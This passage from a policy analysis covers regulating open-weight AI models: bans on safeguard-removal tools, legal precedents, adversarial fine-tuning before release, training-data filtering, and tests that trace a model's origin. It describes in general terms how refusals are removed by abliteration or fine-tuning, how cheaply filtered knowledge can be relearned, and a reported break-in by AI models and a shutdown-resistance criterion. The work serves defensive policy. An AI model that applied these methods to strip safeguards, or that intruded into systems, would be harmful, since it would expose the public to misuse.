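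Banning child abuse generators regardless of purpose seems reasonable, because few people need to study them and nobody has an innocent reason to want one. Applying the same rule to safeguard removal in general would be a mistake. Hugging Face's staff had to turn to an open-weight model to analyse the July attack, and defenders in that position have good reason to want a model that refuses less. The law could exempt good-faith research, but then any hobbyist could claim to be a researcher, and courts would again have to guess at purposes.

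Bans can also push the makers of altered models out of investigators' sight. Investigators can count these models today because their makers publish them on open websites under searchable names. If hubs removed them all, the makers could turn to private groups, file-sharing networks or hosts in other countries, where nobody would be counting. One reply is that many casual users won't follow, which Bengio and colleagues' judgment on hub removals supports. Removal would then stop those casual users, but the government would lose sight of the determined ones, whom it was not going to stop anyway. Whether removal is worthwhile therefore depends on which group the government fears more. If its main worry is a teenager making nude pictures of classmates, removal looks clearly worthwhile. The case is weaker if it is worried about a terrorist group, since visibility was one of the few advantages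 the authorities had.

The last objection is that laws nobody enforces teach people to ignore the law. Janice Nadler found some support for this in *Flouting the Law* (2005). Participants who had read about laws that seemed unjust said afterwards that they were more willing to break unrelated ones. However, they were describing hypothetical behaviour, and the laws they had read about were unjust, not merely unenforced. The finding is therefore a warning about bans that many decent people think are wrong. That would include Hawley's bill if it were applied to downloads, but not a ban on tools for generating child abuse material.

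### The ban on breaking copy protection

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, is a close precedent for these bans. It prohibits both breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools to do so. People break such locks at home, usually alone, with software that costs nothing to copy. Wilful violations for profit carry up to five years in prison for a first offence.

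Warner's bill closely follows the DMCA's wording on tools, including the phrase "only limited commercially significant" purpose, but it leaves out the DMCA's ban on private acts of circumvention. Two of the bill's three tests also require that the maker promote the tool for circumvention, whereas under the DMCA the tool's design is enough. The bill sets statutory damages of $50,000, compared with $200 to $2,500 per violation under the DMCA.

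The DMCA did not keep circumvention tools away from the public. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs. Film studios won an injunction against a magazine that had posted it, but copies quickly spread across the internet and were printed on T-shirts. Free programs that do the same job are still easy to find. The ban on private circumvention also had little visible effect. Huge numbers of people copied their own DVDs without thinking of themselves as offenders, and the authorities left them alone. As a test of expressive law, the ban was close to a failure, because the public did not already share the norm against circumvention and the statute did not lead them to adopt it.

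The result was different for companies. 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops until courts ordered it to stop, and it closed in 2004. No major manufacturer could sell a player that ignored the locks. Copying programs disappeared from shops, but plenty remained online for people who knew where to look. Customers who would have bought a program in a shop had to learn how to find it online, and some presumably didn't bother. A ban on safeguard-removal tools would probably also deter some people and not others, though finding and running a free program is now much easier than it was in 1999.

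The DMCA affected researchers early on. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music protection after an industry group sent him a letter citing the law. He presented it some months later, after going to court. In the summer of 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer visiting a conference in Las Vegas, because his employer sold software that unlocked electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the company. The DMCA already contained exemptions for encryption research and security testing, but researchers found them too narrow to rely on. A broad exemption for good-faith security research came only in 2015, and it lets researchers bypass protections but doesn't cover supplying the tools to do so.

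The takedown argument also has a DMCA precedent. In October 2020 the American recording industry demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, claiming that it circumvented YouTube's protections. GitHub took it down. The program also had many lawful uses, including by journalists and archivists, and GitHub restored it the following month after concluding that it did not break the law. GitHub then set up a $1 million fund to defend developers and promised to review such claims more carefully. The case shows that a legal ground for takedown can get a tool removed quickly even when the claim is bad, and the correction depended on a rich company's willingness to take the developers' side.

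### Export controls on encryption

Until the late 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Americans could use it freely within the country but needed a licence to export it, and the government generally approved only weak versions. Such a policy depends on controlling what crosses the border, which was becoming harder to do with software at the time.

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over possible violations of US export controls, then closed the case without charges. Meanwhile, his supporters published the source code as a printed book, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software. Foreign companies also developed their own encryption products, and in 1999 researchers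 at George Washington University counted 805 of these products from 35 countries. The US government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

The policy probably delayed strong encryption as a default for most of the decade, which may have been the intelligence agencies' aim. Zimmermann's users got strong encryption, but they were enthusiasts. Most people used whatever came with their software, and large American companies obeyed the rules. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser to Americans and a weak one to everyone else, so much of the world's web traffic was poorly protected for several years.

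Export rules on encryption weakened security for people who had done nothing wrong. In 1995 a French researcher used idle workstations to decrypt a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days. Many web servers kept supporting the weak encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could still force some connections to use it.

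The rules on encryption and copy protection changed what established companies sold but had little effect on determined individuals. They are less useful for judging whether a ban on altering models would be worth its drawbacks, because the harms differ. Encryption protects the person who uses it, and copying a DVD at worst costs a studio a sale, whereas an altered model can help its user hurt someone else. A legislator may reasonably accept a ban that is easier to evade and does more collateral damage if it targets a greater harm. That argument still requires evidence that the ban prevents some of the harm, and for copy protection that evidence was thin.

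### When the company cannot check who is covered

A much more recent case involved models that were not open-weight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans.

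Anthropic was about as easy to regulate as a company can be. It ran the models on systems it controlled, wanted to obey, and could end anyone's access within minutes. The directive still missed its target because it depended on a fact about users that the company could not establish. A firm in that position must either break the rule or apply it to everyone, and a careful firm will apply it to everyone. In August, Senator Warner and four Democratic colleagues pressed the administration over what they considered its unpredictable oversight of new models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

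The same thing would happen to a model hub that had to keep safeguard-removal tools from people with bad intentions, or let only genuine researchers download them. The hub has only an account name and perhaps an email address for each user. It could comply with a duty to remove a particular file on notice, because it can check whether it hosts the file. But if the duty depended on who the user is or what he plans, the hub would be pushed towards removing everything or checking every visitor's identity.

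If the weights had been published, the directive would not have had even this effect, because nobody could have switched the models off and foreign users with copies would have noticed no change. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

### A ban aimed at large-scale development

Heavy criminal penalties make more sense where the conduct is hard to hide. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, and temporarily halt some advanced models. A new federal department would inspect powerful models and authorise their release. People who recklessly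 violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. The bill is still in committee and will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends, but Crowell & Moring expect some members of the next Congress to pursue similar ideas.

The maximum sentence is the same as under Hawley's bill, but the likely defendants are very different. A company developing a system of this kind would, at least today, leave the traces of a very large training run, so the chance of detection is high enough for the penalty to matter. Executives would also face prison personally, however few assets their company has. Because recklessness is enough, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a catastrophe.

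The bill's definition of superintelligence may be a bigger problem than detection. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July arguably met the second criterion already. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover existing systems.

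The bill's prison terms also apply to "unaffiliated individuals" as well as corporate decision-makers, and it bans acquiring a prohibited system as well as building one. If a developer anywhere published the weights of a model that met the definition, an American who downloaded it could face the same 20 years in prison as the executive who ordered its training. Prosecutors would have a good chance of finding the executive but very little chance of identifying the downloader.

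## Setting duties before model weights are published

Until a model's weights are published, one known organisation controls them and can test the model, retrain it, or postpone or cancel its release. After publication, control passes to everyone who downloads a copy, and the law can be enforced against very few of them. A duty that applies before release is therefore much easier to enforce than a ban on private alterations, though it also burdens developers whose models would never have caused harm. Lawmakers can keep that burden small by requiring only documents, or they can go further and forbid publication.

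### Documents and licence terms

The mildest duty is to explain how the developer built and tested the model and what dangers it found. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends detailed documentation to help outside researchers study a model and its effects. Documentation also puts the developer's claims on record so that others can test them, though it doesn't prevent misuse. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them adversarially, whether or not they publish the weights.

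A developer can also attach conditions to the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes a use policy that forbids military applications. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else.

To enforce a licence, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and sue in a court that can enforce its judgment against them. The developer has almost no chance of doing all three when that person is working at home. Licences do influence hospitals and banks, whose lawyers read the terms before engineers install a model, so they are useful against careless use by respectable organisations.

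Many developers also impose hardly any terms on how people use their models. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters and 29% of American ones carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which allow almost any use.

### Attacking the model before anyone else can

Developers have usually tested open-weight models by asking them harmful questions and counting refusals, but users can remove the safeguard this measures. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model for harm to find out what a capable attacker could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

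They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, using specialist data and web browsing practice for biology, and contest puzzles in which players break into practice systems for cybersecurity.

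OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability, its term for a level that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether publishing the weights would add much to what people could already download. It therefore compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

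The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests but did worse on the others and in cybersecurity. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

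This is a much better test than counting refusals, and regulators should want other developers to copy it, but it has several weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models as they did gpt-oss, so they underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not undermine the finding that the release added little. A more serious problem is that the tests measure the danger only indirectly. A score on written virology questions does not establish whether a novice could use the model to produce a virus. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself, on a near-final version, and then decided whether to release the model.

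Comparing each model with those already available can also let risk build up. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to 4 points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. After five releases, the best open model could score 20 points higher, even if each one followed the rule. A regulator can prevent this by also setting a fixed ceiling, as OpenAI did with its High level.

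The result also applies only to the attacks and tools available at the time. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can later combine it with better search software or new fine-tuning methods. A sensible rule would leave a margin for such improvements by setting the ceiling below the level the regulator fears.

A university group that publishes a small model could not afford testing on this scale, since the tests could cost more than the model did. The duty makes sense for models among the most capable openly available, and for smaller ones that specialise in a dangerous field such as virology.

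### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse to discuss a subject. The knowledge remains in the weights, so a little fine-tuning can make it available again. Developers can instead remove documents about the subject before training, so that the model never learns the material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology. Their filter works in two stages because fully reviewing hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computation. It first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and immediately passes the roughly 92% that contain fewer than two. A small language model trained to tell dangerous material from ordinary biology then scores the rest, and the filter deletes any that score as too risky. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as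 training.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered versions of the same data. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and deleted everything the blocklist caught, 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

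To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps, or a few hundred at best.

The computing time for the attack still cost only about $17. By the formula for training compute, the attack took 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is under nine hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation, priced at $2 an hour. Finding enough relevant text is a bigger problem for the attacker, since 300 million tokens is as much text as 3,000 novels. Filtering therefore forces the attacker to teach the model a subject rather than just switch off a refusal. That should stop many amateurs, but a state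 laboratory with its own library of papers would have much less trouble.

Filtering also failed to stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them. A filtered model with a search tool can retrieve and use a paper that was not in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that another defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

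OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company had filtered the model's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found that they performed about equally well in biology. The results of the two studies may be compatible, because OpenAI only reduced those datasets, while O'Brien and colleagues removed everything their filter flagged. A model may be able to learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. *Deep Ignorance* also isolates the effect of filtering better, because its models differed only in their data. But those models were small and performed well below the best of their size, so it is unclear how long filtering would keep a much larger model from acquiring the removed knowledge.

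The method suits knowledge that is rare and easy to separate from everything else. It looks much less promising for cybersecurity. A developer could remove explicit hacking guides but could hardly remove programming, and a model that can find and repair software flaws has learned most of what it needs to exploit them.

### Claims of tamper resistance

Other researchers have tried to train finished models so that later fine-tuning fails to restore harmful behaviour. Such a safeguard would be ideal for a regulator, because the developer could install it once and every copy would include it.

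*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, warned against relying on such methods yet. Its case studies found that testing safeguards is extremely difficult and that the tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. Researchers can report only on the attacks they tried, and a defence that survives all of those may still fail when somebody changes the speed of training or uses different data. The study recommends limiting each claim about a safeguard to a precisely described kind of attacker.

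Later work has mostly supported the warning. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, a well-known method, out of their comparison partly because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. The UK AI Security Institute says people can undo current methods of this type in minutes with a few dozen training examples. It considers the two most important techniques to be filtering training data and giving outside auditors full access to the model. The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its support for filtering isn't independent evidence, but no safeguard added after training has a comparable published result.

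A regulator should give credit for a claim of tamper resistance only if it specifies what the model withstood, such as 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning on a named subject. A second team can then try to repeat the test.

### Staged and refused releases

A developer can also publish in steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. Today the approach is more useful if the early stages run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can see what people try to do with the model and can still decide not to publish the weights. Publishing a smaller model first reveals much less, because the developer can't see how people use a model they have downloaded.

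Restricting downloads to approved people may not keep model weights from becoming public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Because a single dishonest or careless recipient can leak the weights, a developer should share them this way only if it would accept their full publication.

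The strictest option is to keep the weights of some models closed. This prevents the harm most reliably, provided that nobody steals the weights, but it also gives up the most benefits of open release. An article in Just Security proposes matching the form of release to each model's risk, which seems right in principle. Under such a rule, developers would release most models freely, keep some on their own servers for a period first, and keep a few there.

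### The dispute over restricting release

Opponents say restrictions would sacrifice large and visible benefits. The UK AI Security Institute itself calls open-weight systems the lifeblood of open research and credits them with letting many outsiders look for faults and with reducing market concentration. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

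Opponents also object to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from some altered copies. Critics replied that nobody could give such an assurance about a published model, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. A duty to test before release avoids most of this objection, because it makes the developer responsible only for its own work.

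A US export rule issued in January 2025 required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule exempted any model that its developer had "published". A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to release them to the whole world. The essay calls the rule largely symbolic for this and other reasons. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

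The exemption makes practical sense because there is little point in controlling the export of a file that anyone can download. But that reasoning applies only after publication, and the rule did not control the decision to publish. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and could disrupt innovation and American influence. This is a strong argument against trying to keep a public file from particular countries, but a much weaker one against regulating whether the file is published.

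If export controls work only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argues, those points lie before publication. A government can control the transfer of unpublished weights and the sale of chips for training new models. It can also make companies check who opens accounts on their hosted models. These checks matter because of distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A foreign developer that collects enough answers from a closed American model can train some of that model's abilities into its own and publish the weights.

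In the United States, a power to forbid publication also has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless.

Older court cases differ on whether the law can restrict publishing software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS was a form of speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights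 look closer to DeCSS, since nobody can learn an opinion by reading billions of numbers. Still, researchers do publish weights to show one another what they have made.

The Supreme Court set out the relevant protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof there. An office that licensed weights could work under the same conditions if the law gave it a deadline of, say, 60 days and allowed publication if it missed the deadline. The deadline would force the office to have testers ready, which is probably good. A duty to test and report would be easier to defend than a power to refuse, though developers could still object that the state was compelling them to speak.

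### When the developer is in China

All of these duties work only if the developer has to obey them, but many of the most widely used open models now come from China. According to Hugging Face figures cited by the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the site between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. The site also hosts more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

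A country can write its law to cover foreign developers, as the EU has done, but a fine matters only to a company with customers or property within reach. It would matter to Alibaba, which sells cloud services around the world, but not to a laboratory whose only foreign business is uploading files. Strict duties at home could then push users towards models that no domestic regulator has examined. The day after the June 2026 directive led Anthropic to switch off two models, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised its borderless availability, according to Lawfare. Z.AI must have prepared the release long before, but it was well placed to benefit from the shutdown.

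The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November. For seven months their staff collected documents and briefings from the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no American open model competes at the price and performance customers want. The report compares the models with Huawei telephone equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

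The report's most alarming claim is about the newest open model from Z.AI, which the report calls by its older name, Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that someone could remove the Z.AI model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The developer competes with Chinese companies, so its comparison needs independent confirmation. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did identify the Z.AI model as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far.

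Most of the committees' main recommendations apply to Americans, whom Congress can bind. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the committees also want a national initiative to produce American open-weight models with public computing power. These measures could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do almost nothing about a criminal who downloads a Chinese model, because the restrictions cover only federal work and critical infrastructure.

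The administration has considered a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters report in Hindustan Times. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

The Manhattan Institute would use competition more directly. American AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes granting it to companies that promise to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This could draw honest users away from Chinese models and subject more releases to outside testing. However, the schedule would put evaluators under pressure to approve models that companies had already promised.

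Governments can also test foreign models themselves, which is easy when the weights are open because inspectors can download them. NIST's testing centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. The result is better evidence about casual misuse than about determined attackers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That is enough time for standard tests but probably too short for fine-tuning like OpenAI's, so a fuller assessment would have to follow. By then many people will have downloaded the model, but the results can still help hubs decide whether to keep hosting it and serve as a warning to those who need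 to defend themselves.

### What to ask for before release

For developers within its reach, a regulator could ask for the following.

| What the developer submits | How the regulator can check it | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for the model after fine-tuning for harm | Give outside testers the weights and have them repeat part of the work | Attackers find better methods later |
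| A comparison with existing open models and with a fixed ceiling | Download the existing models and run the same tests, with the same fine-tuning | The tests may be poor substitutes for real harm |
| A description of what the developer filtered from the training data | Inspect the filter and samples of the data, then question the model on the removed subjects | Users can supply the missing information |
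| The attacks that any tamper-resistant safeguard withstood, with their cost | Pay an independent team to break it | The team may miss an attack that works |
| A release plan that says which findings would stop publication | Compare it with what the developer later does | The developer may set the bar too high |
| Documentation and licence terms | Read them and test the factual claims | Private users may ignore the terms |

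The regulator also needs to know that the published model is the one the testers examined. The developer can submit a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the file. Altering even one number in the weights changes the code, so anyone can check the published file by calculating its code and comparing the two. If the developer changes the model late, as often happens, it should report the new code and repeat the most important tests.

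A developer that skips the whole procedure is easy to catch because the release is public, and a regulator can check new releases on the main hubs against its files in an afternoon. False test results are harder to detect, so the outside testers should choose which experiments to repeat, and the developer should not know their choice in advance.

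## Finding modified models and tracing them to their source

Enforcing a rule on modified models requires finding them and working out where they came from. Published ones are fairly easy to find, because their makers usually want people to download them. Their origin is harder to establish, because a publisher can omit or lie about the model they were built from. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests of whether one model was derived from another, and some of these are now very accurate.

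### What the public counts include

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. The site held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, so roughly 0.2% were abliterated.

A count like this depends on uploaders labelling their models honestly. It leaves out models altered by other methods or published under innocuous names. It may also include the same model several times, because uploaders often post one set of weights in several compressed formats. The tenfold rise is probably more informative than the total, but some of it may come from people switching to abliteration from older techniques.

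The removal tool's creator, who claimed 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads in The Irish Times, has an interest in the tool looking popular. His figures also overlap with the Hugging Face count, so adding the two would double-count. His claim works out to about 3,700 downloads per model, but downloads don't measure the number of users. One user may download a model many times, and some servers download it again whenever they restart, while a single downloaded copy can serve thousands of people.

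Researchers have counted modified image models more carefully. In 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for image generators. They found almost 35,000 variants made to depict identifiable people, 96% of which depicted women. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Many of the descriptions suggested the variants were meant for making intimate images, but the researchers could not tell how many images people made. They also missed any model whose description hid its purpose.

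Internet scans can find open-weight models that are in use. Popular programs for running these models can answer requests over a network, so a scanner can contact many internet addresses and record which ones reply as such a program would. The SentinelOne and Censys study discussed earlier found about 175,000 exposed machines in 130 countries this way. The most common of these programs accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting, so the scan covers only people who opened their machines to the internet, often by accident.

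### What a model hub can do

A hub holds the model files, so it can do more than outsiders who search its pages. The simplest measure is to ask uploaders where a model came from. Hugging Face has a field for naming the base model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research showing that over 60% of models on the site document no parent. If a widely used base model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the hub could not list all the models derived from it.

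Making the field compulsory would take little effort and would fill most of the gaps left by carelessness. Some people would lie, but a false statement is easier to act on than a blank, and the hub could check what people enter with the tests described below.

Hubs can also restrict downloads. Hugging Face lets a model's owner require users to log in and share their contact details, and the owner can also choose to approve each request. Someone who publishes an altered model has little reason to turn this on, so the hub would have to impose it. Even then, one approved user could repost the files elsewhere, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

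Casper and colleagues point out that hubs can struggle to identify models that break their rules, and models they do remove may reappear. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, partly under pressure from payment companies. Within two months, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, often under less revealing names. The creator of a tool that removes models' refusals told NPR that he is working to keep the tool accessible if hubs take down abliterated models. Removal can still put off casual users, but to keep a model off, a hub has to recognise it when it returns under another name, and comparing file hashes catches only exact copies.

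After a hub removes a model, its download records may show investigators which accounts or network addresses fetched the file. If the model was an illegal generator of child abuse images, those records could provide good leads. For ordinary altered models, requiring hubs to keep these records would mostly create a register of hobbyists and researchers. The records also become less useful each time somebody passes on a copy, and they don't show what people did with the model.

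### Comparing weights

An examiner uses a provenance test to check whether one model derives from another. The examiner can compare the models' weights, compare their outputs, look for a mark planted in the model, or look for a mark planted in the text it generates. Each method requires different access.

| Approach | What the examiner needs | Effect of ordinary fine-tuning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
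| Comparing weights | The weight files of both models | Usually small, even after long training | Models behind a hosted service |
| Comparing outputs | The ability to question the suspect model, the candidate base and some unrelated models | Moderate; the test misses some relatives | Models that nobody outside can question |
| A mark in the model | The ability to question the suspect, and the secret key to the mark | Depends heavily on the method | Models released without a mark |
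| A mark in the text | A sample of text and the secret key | Can erase the mark | Text from software that never added the mark |

Comparing two models' weights gives the strongest evidence of whether one was derived from the other. Training from scratch starts with random weights, whose influence never entirely disappears. Fine-tuning starts with another model's finished weights and usually changes them only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether two models were trained independently.

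Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, each with its own list of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so unit 17 in one model is no more similar to unit 17 in a separately trained model than to any other unit in that model. But unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy still closely resembles unit 17 in the base model.

The examiner compares every unit in one model's layer with every unit in the same layer of the other model. A matching algorithm then pairs the units to maximize their total similarity. If the models are unrelated, the pairs come out in random order. If one descends from the other, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The examiner calculates the probability, called a p-value, that a random order would line up at least this well. A very small p-value is strong evidence of a link. The examiner then combines the p-values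 from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture (210 pairs). The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself received. The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly found no link between them. This matters in a dispute because a developer accused of copying will often reply that both companies trained on the same public text.

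Someone who deliberately disguises a copy can defeat this version of the test. The team designed a more robust version that still detected descent after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Its scores are not exact p-values, but for 141 unrelated pairs of models they were spread about as evenly as p-values would be.

Later studies also mostly find that the signal survives ordinary changes. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) scored related versions of GPT-2 on a scale where unrelated models came out near zero. Quantised versions, whose weights are stored less precisely to save space, scored at least 0.996. Fine-tuning and pruning, which deletes some of the weights, lowered the score, but never below 0.855. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older measures of weight similarity dropped more clearly after extensive fine-tuning. An examiner should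 therefore use several measures and compare each score with those of unrelated pairs of models.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers starts from its own random weights and inherits none. In *Training Leaves Traces*, distilled models scored about 0.002 on weight comparison, even though their answers had become more like those of the model they learned from.

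The test is also fast enough to run on every model on a hub. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads samples from a model's files and compares them with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and the whole test takes about two minutes on a laptop. At that speed, 100 ordinary computers could check 2.9 million models in about 40 days. The tool can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others.

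The tool's accuracy is uncertain because the test was small and was run by the tool's own developers. They compared 15 real models with eight possible parents. The tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the eight, and reported no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. But a tool with a true false-positive rate of almost 3% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors in 107 comparisons. This evidence is strong enough for a hub to suggest a parent and let the uploader object, but not for automatic penalties.

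### Comparing outputs

Companies often offer a model only as an online service, where outsiders can ask questions but cannot see the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares models' answers instead of their weights. This method works because a fine-tuned model tends to keep much of its parent's behavior, including on subjects the fine-tuning did not cover.

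Suppose an examiner suspects that an online model derives from a particular base model. The examiner writes 1,000 short prompts that could continue in many ways, avoiding ones like "To be or not to", which almost every model would complete identically. The examiner sends the prompts to the suspect model, the candidate base and an unrelated control model, and records only the first token of each reply. The suspect's token matches the base's on 600 prompts (60%) and the control's on 450 (45%). Even the unrelated model matches often because language models are trained on much of the same text.

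The z-score measures how large this gap is compared with the fluctuations that chance would normally produce:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 1,000] = 0.15 / 0.0221 ≈ 6.8

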